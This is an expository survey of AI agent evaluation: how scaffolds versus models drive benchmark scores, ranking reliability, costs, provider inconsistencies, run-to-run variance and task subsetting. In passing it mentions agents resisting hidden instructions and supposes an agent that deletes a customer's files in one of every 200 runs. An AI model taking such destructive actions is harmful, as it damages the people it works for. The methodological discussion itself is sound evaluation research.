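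*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that require a series of calls to online services, running each task five times. The models' scores fell within seven points of each other when at least one successful run counted as solving a task, but spread over 44 points when all five runs had to succeed. Repeated runs can therefore separate agents that look alike on their best attempts. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy misses these differences, because accuracy counts every failed attempt and so already reflects some of them.

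How much results vary depends on the agent as well as the task. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated the same 50 tasks under the same conditions, the share of tasks whose results changed ranged from 18% for an OpenAI model to 46% for an Anthropic model.

More consistent results aren't always better. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis. For one type of task, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right in all three attempts. Poor results on those tasks persisted when the agents tried again.

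None of these results shows whether the newest models have become better at handling reworded requests or recognizing their own failures. Newer models are harder to attack, but an agent can resist a hidden instruction without being able to detect when its answer is wrong.

### What would settle the question

The most useful data would come from many current agents attempting the same tasks, in the same scaffold, with a checked answer key and at least 20 runs per task. Evaluators could then compare agents with equal accuracy. If one of them is more consistent or handles reworded tasks better, they should repeat the test on new tasks, because the difference may be noise. If the difference appears again, it reflects something that accuracy doesn't measure.

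The repeat matters because noise also lowers a metric's correlation with accuracy. Robustness to rewording may look unrelated to accuracy in the 15-model study partly because the clean τ-bench set has only 26 tasks, so one or two changed results can noticeably move the score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separating the variation between attempts at a task from the variation between tasks, and including both in the uncertainty of the final score. Evaluators could then tell whether a gap of 0.02 in reliability is larger than noise would explain.

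Evaluators need to test confidence separately, using several versions of the question, to distinguish a model's ability to judge its own answers from the effect of a particular prompt. They should also report scores alongside those of a baseline agent that states the same confidence every time. An agent that doesn't score better than this baseline hasn't shown that it can tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

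Even a careful benchmark can't show which measures matter after release. To find out, companies would have to record how agents fail in use and check whether consistency, robustness and confidence scores had predicted those failures better than accuracy alone. If the scores had not, most buyers could skip the extra tests.

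## Does a score belong to the model or to the software around it?

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one standard scaffold. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. That gain of 9.5 points is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the standard scaffold.

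Some researchers claim that the software around a model, called the scaffold, often affects the score more than the model does. They limit this claim to tasks that take many steps and models that are about equally capable.

Their explanation is that a model's only memory between calls is what the scaffold puts in its prompt. The scaffold also determines how to report a failed command, whether to retry it and when to stop. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can correct one only if the scaffold includes evidence of the mistake in the prompt.

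### Splitting the variance

To separate the two influences, evaluators can run every model in every scaffold and look at how much the scores vary. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and in a full grid it splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = model + scaffold + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' averages, and the scaffold part is the variance of the scaffolds' averages. The interaction is the remainder, which is large when a scaffold helps some models more than others. The table shows an invented grid.

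| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 46 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 49 | 49.5 |
| Average | 48 | 52 | 50 |

Each model's average is 0.5 points from the overall average of 50, so the model contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance. Each scaffold's average is 2 points away, so the scaffold contributes 4. The four scores are 4, 5, 0 and 1 points from 50, so the total variance is (16 + 25 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 10.5, which leaves 6.25 for the interaction between model and scaffold. The model accounts for about 2% of the variance, the scaffold for 38% and the interaction for 60%. The ranking also reverses, with model 2 leading by 4 points in scaffold A and model 1 leading by 6 points in scaffold B.

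Zhang and colleagues instead calculate how much each model's score varies between scaffolds and average that over the models. They also calculate how much the scores on each scaffold vary between models and average that over the scaffolds. Both figures include the interaction. In the invented grid they would be 10.25 and 6.5, a ratio of 1.6, although the scaffold part alone is 16 times the model part. Including the interaction doesn't change which figure is larger, but it can make the ratio between them much smaller.

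### The experiment behind the claim

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with two runs per task. The minimal scaffold gives the model its whole history and raw error messages. The improved one shortens the history, offers only relevant tools and retries failed calls. The full one also checks the agent's work at each step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

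| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The reported ratio of scaffold variance to model variance is 7.8. Splitting the variation in the same scores into three parts gives 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the scaffold and 1.81 for their interaction, so the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the total.

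In the logs, agents using the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something that had worked. The full scaffold caught many failed edits and useless tests before the agent submitted its work. These differences may explain how the better scaffolds helped.

The choice of models and scaffolds made a large ratio likely, because the three models were within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ranged from bare to elaborate. This is a fair test of a claim about comparable models, but the ratio can't be applied to other sets of models and scaffolds, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim it can. Without the minimal scaffold, the scaffold part is still 19 times the model part.

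The evidence that rankings change is weaker. The paper compares pairs of models across pairs of scaffolds and counts six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one successful run out of 200.

### Other comparisons of scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

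On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Those figures exclude runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service. When Starace counted such runs as failures, the largest gap for Opus was 14 points. The ReAct agent also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool. The gap still comes from the scaffold, but because the tools differed, it doesn't show that the planning or the rater produced it.

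Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus. It was only 6 points for GPT-5.5 on those questions, so sensitivity to the scaffold also differed between companies' models. Planning everything first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the best result on the harder questions (86.0%) but gave Haiku its worst result on the easier ones (22.6%).

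A scaffold can also change cost much more than accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, accuracy differed by at most 8 points, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

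The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure with one model is about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn. An agent that resends its instructions and history at every turn would normally use far more, so Goose's count may leave some tokens out. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose tokens they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

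The evidence from τ-bench is weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the benchmark's four official scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. But each combination ran only once on each of 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and the paper says chance could produce differences of about that size.

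HAL's results show that a score depends on how well the model and scaffold work together, as well as on the scaffold's average quality. Kapoor and colleagues tested two scaffolds that operate web browsers. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company. They also found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark were more accurate than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

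*The Open Agent Leaderboard* covers a wider range of models and concludes that the model is still the dominant factor. It tested five models in five scaffolds on six benchmarks, without tuning the scaffolds to any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 takes four of the top five places, with success rates of 73%, 67%, 66% and 62% in different scaffolds, at $3.78 to $8.54 per task. Gemini 3 Pro ties for fourth place at 62% and costs $0.66 per task.

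Changing the scaffold therefore changes Opus's score by at least 11 points, and possibly more, since its result in the remaining scaffold isn't in the top five. But the two open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 18 to 29 points on average. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim, which covers only models of similar strength.

In two analyses of coding agents, scores varied about as much with the scaffold (the software around the model) as with the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public SWE-bench entries. For models that appear with several scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. For scaffolds that appear with several models, it was 12.0. The teams behind these entries put different amounts of work into their agents, so the gaps don't isolate the scaffold's effect. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a more controlled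 benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

### Evidence that the scaffold matters little

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Dan, Da and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro and ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 remaining tasks, with one counted run per task. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

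| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the interaction 0.4%. The other 65% was unexplained variation between runs. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, accuracy hardly depended on the scaffold, but Inkling did clearly worse in Pi.

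The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, but only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

### Why 88% and 0.3% are not comparable

The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in one study and 0.3% in the other, but these are percentages of different totals. Zhang and colleagues analyzed average scores, and averaging removes the differences between easy and hard tasks and largely cancels out chance. Dan and colleagues analyzed single runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. Most of the variance between single runs comes from task difficulty and chance, which leaves only small shares for the model and the scaffold.

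A single run that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). The nine averages in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table have a mean of 93.9%, so single runs have a variance of about 0.057, or 570 squared percentage points. The nine averages have a variance of 18.4 squared percentage points. Model, scaffold and their interaction can therefore explain only about 3% of the variance in single runs, however much they affect the ranking.

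The table shows both studies on both scales. The value in the last column for Zhang and colleagues is an estimate based on their average score of 58.1%, which implies a variance of about 2,430 for single runs.

| Study | Part | Share of variance in average scores | Share of variance in single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Model | 3% | 0.02% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scaffold | 88% | 0.7% |
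| Dan and colleagues | Model | 80% | 2.7% |
| Dan and colleagues | Scaffold | 9% | 0.3% |

A scaffold effect of 8.5 to 13 points makes up less than 1% of the variance in single runs, even though any developer would care about a difference that large. The 0.3% in SWE-Bench Pro V2 therefore doesn't prove that scaffolds are unimportant. The scaffold's share is meaningful only in comparison with the model's share on the same scale.

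The studies still disagree after this correction, since the scaffold part is 30 times the model part in one study and about a ninth of it in the other. Much of the difference comes from Inkling, whose average solve rate is about 8 points lower than those of the other two models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are closer to the comparable models that Zhang and colleagues had in mind, but they solve at least 95.6% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold can't add much. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is good evidence that the scaffold matters little for strong models on tasks they can nearly always solve, but weak evidence about harder tasks.

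### When the scaffold changes the ranking

A scaffold can change scores a lot without making the model ranking wrong. If a new scaffold raises every model's score by 10 points, the order stays the same. The order can change only if the scaffold and model interact, meaning that the scaffold affects some models' scores more than others.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight benchmarks, changing the scaffold altered agents' scores but roughly preserved their ranking. The paper suggests that most scaffolds may suit most models about equally well, so the few built for one model family have little effect on the overall ranking. Because many of the agents differ widely in ability, the overall ranking can be fairly stable even if neighbours often change places.

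In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured this directly, using 30,859 runs from HAL and another collection of benchmarks, the Harbor Index. They calculated how far a ranking reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. With unlimited tasks, the formula for a single benchmark is:

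reliability of the model ranking = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction ÷ number of scaffolds)

The reliability formula leaves out the scaffold's own variance because it affects all models equally. Suppose the model variance and the model-scaffold interaction variance are both 4. With one scaffold, the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, and adding tasks can't raise it. With four scaffolds, it is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

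Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings in their data by at most about 0.10. The individual estimates are uncertain because most of HAL's benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds, but the formula shows why more tasks can't make up for too few scaffolds.

The interactions in the two grids are about the same size, 1.8 and 2.1 squared points, but the models are much further apart in SWE-Bench Pro V2 than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In the experiment, the interaction is about three times the model variance, so readers can't trust the order of the three models. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, it is about a seventh of the model variance, so Inkling's last place is secure.

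Zhang and colleagues also doubt that adding benchmarks would solve the problem, because each would come with its own scaffold. Hardy and colleagues are more optimistic about using more benchmarks to rank models across many kinds of work. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This assumes that the new benchmarks are as informative as the old ones and share enough models and scaffolds to connect the results.

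### Three ways to compare models

One remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models in mini-swe-agent on chains of 20 coding requests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%. The scaffold alone can't explain the gap, since both models used the same one, but it could still have widened the gap if it suited the newer model better.

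This design is the cheapest, because each model needs only one set of runs, but the ranking may not hold in another scaffold. The scaffold can also do so much of the work that it hides the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test of collecting and cleaning trade records. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then had the models make those decisions and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 and two older open-weight models scored 0. A fixed scaffold should therefore leave the model to do the work the benchmark is meant to measure.

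Another remedy is to give each model its best scaffold. This suits buyers, who want to know what each product can do. The main ranking in SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes close to this, with most Claude models run in Claude Code, most GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and the rest in mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues therefore report results for each combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold.

Finding the best scaffold takes work, and evaluators may not put the same effort into every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study and did less for the others. Evaluators can skip this work by using each developer's own scaffold, but it may not be the best one. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which commercial models did best in their developers' own software. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations and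 found instead that how well such pairings ranked depended on the kind of task. It used one run per task and didn't fully match settings and budgets, so some of the differences it found may have other causes.

Choosing the highest of several scores also biases the result upward. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good for a model, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested in only one scaffold won't be inflated in this way. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

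The most informative remedy is to test every scaffold with every model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four coding scaffolds with up to four models on six benchmarks and repeated the runs. It gave the scaffolds the same permissions and budgets but let each keep its own prompts and control loop. The ranking of the scaffolds changed between models and between benchmarks.

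Each scaffold in the grid is scored relative to the best one for the same model. If a model's best scaffold scores 60 on a benchmark and another scores 48, the other gets 80%. These percentages are averaged over the benchmarks, and the models' averages are then combined with a geometric mean, which lowers the total of a scaffold that works badly with any one model. Runs that end abnormally count as zero, even if the agent had solved the task. OpenCode came first overall. This ranking is useful to a company that expects to change models often, while a company committed to one model would learn more from that model's own results.

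A grid costs more to run as the number of combinations grows. This one, with some extra tests, produced 52,168 trajectories, but the three-by-three experiment by Zhang and colleagues cost only about $216 in model fees. They regard two models in two scaffolds as the minimum. That is enough to reveal a reversal, but not to estimate how often other scaffolds would cause one.

An evaluator with little money could run all the models in one scaffold, then rerun those with the closest scores in two or three others, because changing the scaffold is most likely to change the order of those models. All these designs depend on evaluators disclosing which scaffold they used.

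Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that performance is a property of the pairing of model and scaffold, not of the model alone. This is right for a company that buys a finished agent, since it will never use the two parts separately. But a company that already has its own scaffold needs to know which model to put in it, and a model's results with someone else's scaffold can mislead it.

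### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need two groups of models, one with similar abilities and one with widely different abilities. Evaluators would have to measure ability with tests that don't use a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard they used to pick comparable models may reflect differences between scaffolds.

Every model should run in at least five or six scaffolds that people use, with the same time limits and budgets. The tasks should take many steps, and typical agents should solve about 30% to 70% of them, so that a better model or a better scaffold can raise the score. To learn why a scaffold helps, evaluators could also remove one component at a time, such as its checks on the agent's work.

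Each combination of model and scaffold needs repeated runs on the same tasks, because evaluators can't tell a real interaction between the two from chance with a single run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates variation between repeated runs from the effects of the model, the scaffold and their interaction on medical tasks.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, the scaffold part will usually be larger than the model part among the close models. If the model part is larger even there, on several sets of long tasks, their claim is wrong. Whether people can trust model rankings is a separate question that depends on the interaction between model and scaffold. The evaluators could test this by leaving out one scaffold, predicting the order of the models in it, and then running it.

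The result would still apply only to models and scaffolds like those in the experiment. Testing nearly identical scaffolds would make the choice of model look decisive, and vice versa, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are. Those on both sides should therefore agree on which models and scaffolds to test before anyone sees a score.

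## Can large comparisons be run and repeated?

Testing every model in several scaffolds multiplies the number of runs, as does nearly everything else a full comparison needs. Hardy and colleagues count 1,117 tasks across HAL's nine benchmarks. The table shows how the number of runs and their cost would grow for a comparison on those tasks, at about $1.84 per run, the average in the original HAL study.

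| Design | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model in one scaffold, one run per task | 1,117 | $2,100 |
| Nine models | 10,053 | $18,500 |
| Two scaffolds for each model | 20,106 | $37,000 |
| Five runs per task, to measure consistency | 100,530 | $185,000 |
| Four sets of conditions, to measure robustness | 402,120 | $740,000 |

The four conditions are the ones in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests: normal, reworded requests, reformatted tools and data, and faults.

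### The bill

HAL's $40,000 study stopped near the third row of the table, and Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run per task for most agents. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the study, so they ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

The average cost of testing one agent was $13 on ScienceAgentBench and over $450 on Online Mind2Web. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* lists one agent that cost $2,829 to test on GAIA, about 20 times the median for that benchmark.

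HAL had grown to 26,597 runs by April 2026, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The article calculates that eight runs per task would have raised the original bill to about $320,000. It also estimates that testing one agent on PaperBench, which asks for replications of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the work. OpenAI built a version that halves the cost of the runs by not executing the agent's code, so it doesn't test whether the replication works.

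Running newer benchmarks can take billions of tokens. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, but Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its leaderboard result and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, those results would cost $6,500 and $21,600. Terminal-Bench funds its leaderboard runs partly with grants from companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It publishes the data behind the results so outsiders can check them, but few could afford to repeat the runs.

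Providers' spending limits may slow a large evaluation even when the evaluator has enough money. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their study, Anthropic limited customers in its highest spending tier to $5,000 a month by default, and a larger test needed special approval.

### Making the software work together

HAL's evaluation harness has to connect agents, benchmarks and models that come from different teams. The table shows the main obstacles the HAL team met.

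| Obstacle | Example | HAL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible benchmarks and scaffolds | Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week | Every scaffold provides one function that takes tasks and returns answers |
| Frozen dependencies | A benchmark needs old software packages that conflict with the agent's | The benchmark and the agent run in separate environments |
| Slow testing | Running tasks one after another can take weeks | Hundreds of virtual machines run tasks at once, which takes hours |
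| Silent failures | An agent exceeds a provider's request limit, returns nothing, and the grader marks it wrong | The team changed scaffolds to prevent such failures |
| Incompatible model interfaces | A software library didn't recognize GPT-5 as a reasoning model | The team uses one library for all providers and fixed many of its bugs |
| Changed interfaces | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini no longer accepted a setting that many scaffolds used | The team repaired the scaffolds |

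Three of these responses are general designs that other evaluators can reuse. The other three require people to repair software, and to repair it again when a provider changes something else. One bug in HAL's logging software took months to fix, even though the team was in direct contact with the software's developers.

Evaluators who freeze every software package avoid some of this work and can repeat an old test more exactly, but the old packages may not support a new model. Updating the packages may slightly change the agent's behavior, which makes its new score harder to compare with the old one.

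Large companies have similar trouble. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*.

Tasks can also break after release, when outside software they depend on changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders.

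### When the model changes but its name doesn't

HAL's evaluation harness can't make a provider keep serving the same model. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the provider Together AI began serving it under the old version's name. Anyone who tested "DeepSeek R1" through Together AI before and after that day was testing two different models, even if everything else stayed the same.

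Providers may also serve compressed models, which store their weights less precisely. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could by default send one request to a version with 4-bit weights and the next to a version with 8-bit weights. Kapoor and colleagues document both problems but don't list a fix for either.

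Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, cut replies short, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. One provider didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting for a model, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

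These differences are probably larger than a careful evaluator would see, because Epoch AI deliberately counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, whereas it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. A careful evaluator would still have trouble with new models, which providers served noticeably worse than established ones, and independent evaluators usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

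An evaluator can avoid many of them by using the model developer's own service. But this sends the developer the benchmark's tasks, which may be unacceptable if the tasks are supposed to stay private.

### How computing resources change scores

An agent that writes and runs code also needs memory and processor time, and it can fail a task by running out of either if the benchmark sets tight limits. In internal experiments, Anthropic ran agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, more than the gap between many adjacent entries on leaderboards.

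Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs under strict resource limits, 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and 0.5% with no limit. Scores didn't change by more than chance would explain between the first two settings. Most of the gain therefore came from raising resources beyond three times the specified amount, when few errors were left to remove. This suggests that agents with plenty of memory could also use approaches that a smaller machine would not support.

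Developers choose the processor and memory limits for their own benchmark runs, and a smaller machine makes the test harder. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists 32 processors and 48 GB of memory for each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, compared with 2 processors and 8 GB for its other coding benchmarks.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's team ran tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Each task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely or never reach. This makes the test fairer, but an evaluator has to pay for machines that may run for hours.

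### Chance differences between runs

An agent's score varies between runs even when the model, scaffold and machine stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by testing three open-weight models in two scaffolds, each at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs.

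The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation of the ten scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could therefore see a 3-point gain even if the change had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make scores repeatable. At that setting, Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs in one scaffold. The setting also lowered the average accuracy of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

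Small differences early in a run can decide whether it succeeds. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and inserted the code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and passed.

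The results show that a single run can't establish which of two agents like these is better when their scores differ by 2 or 3 points. They don't show how much the scores of current leaders vary, because these models are much weaker than today's best, and an agent that solves almost every task has less room to vary.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Princeton University lists two agents tied for first place on HAL's version of the τ-bench airline test, at 56.0%, and a third agent at 54.0%. If p is the accuracy and n the number of tasks, the typical error from chance is:

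standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The third agent solved one task fewer than the agents that scored 56%. For a score of 56% on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Allowing two standard errors either way, those agents' accuracy on a much larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

Detecting small differences takes far more tasks. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which is called 80% power. If the two agents' true accuracies are p₁ and p₂:

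runs per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. For agents that solve 49% and 51% of tasks, the formula gives about 9,800 runs per agent. At HAL's average price, the comparison would cost about $36,000, nearly as much as the whole HAL study.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, so each one needs a different task. Running 50 tasks 196 times each would give the same number of runs but much less information about how the agent would do on other tasks, because an agent that can't solve a task fails it every time.

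Evaluators can reduce the number by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Both agents will usually pass the easy tasks and fail the very hard ones, so only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If d is the difference in accuracy:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of tasks with different results − d²) ÷ d²

Suppose that on 6% of the tasks only the first agent succeeds, and on another 4% only the second does. The first is still 2 points ahead, but their results differ on just 10% of tasks. The formula then gives about 1,950 tasks, a fifth of the earlier number. If the agents' results were unrelated, they would differ on about half of the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

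Readers can pair results only if evaluators publish the result for each task. A reader who has only the two overall percentages has to use the first formula, even if both agents attempted the same tasks.

Repeating the whole benchmark reduces the effect of variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs nine full runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Nine full runs of 500 tasks make 4,500 task runs, less than half of the 9,800 above. The number is lower because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. The results can therefore show which agent is better at those tasks, but not whether it would also do better on new ones.

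Developers often use fewer runs. Laguna's scores are averages of four runs, which by the same calculation would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 points.

These costs may be one reason HAL has paused adding new models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* attributes the pause to noise in single-run scores and the cost of reducing it, but Princeton University's notice mentions only the team's move to reliability work. Anyone comparing newer models can no longer rely on HAL.

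### Testing on fewer tasks

The most direct way to save money is to leave out tasks that don't help rank agents. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails has no effect on their order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% in earlier tests. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

The selected tasks mostly preserve the order of the agents. In the study's test with new scaffolds, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The agents' full scores were much harder to predict. Predictions from the selected tasks explained up to 90% of the variation in full scores when the method left out one agent at a time, but at most 65% when it left out a whole scaffold.

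The pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order are probably the closest ones, and buyers are often choosing between such pairs. The method also needs results from agents that have already attempted every task, so someone has to pay to run the full benchmark first, and again as agents improve. On SciCode, only four tasks fell in the middle range, which was too few to use.

Choosing tasks at random avoids relying on results from older agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research that found random selection hard to outperform, especially for systems unlike those already tested. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that results varied a lot from one random selection to the next. Both findings can hold because random selection favours no particular kind of agent, but any one selection may be unrepresentative. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*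 (2026), random sets of 40 tasks kept about 94% of pairs in the same order as the full test. A deliberately chosen set of 40 needed 17% of the full test's runs.

Aggarwal and colleagues check their selection of desktop tasks by choosing tasks using the results of all agents but one, then comparing the remaining agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full benchmark. Other evaluators could use the same method. It shows whether the selection works for an agent that had no part in it, although a future agent may differ more from the others than the held-out agent does.

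An evaluator with several benchmarks can also run a few tasks from each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for all the tasks, and would still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. But 14 tasks are too few to measure accuracy precisely on any one benchmark, since an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

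Smaller tests are also worse at finding rare but serious failures. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in one of every 200 runs. A 300-task benchmark has a 78% chance of including at least one such run, while a 90-task selection has a 36% chance. A selection that ranks agents well by accuracy may therefore be a poor test of safety.

These savings are modest compared with those for ordinary language-model tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computing needed for some of those tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the models' ranking. The largest reduction it reports for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

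### Reusing logs

A company, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because they can't use each other's results. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for sharing results and software that converts logs from several popular evaluation harnesses into that format. HAL publishes its full logs, encrypted so that automated programs can't collect the tasks and answers for training data.

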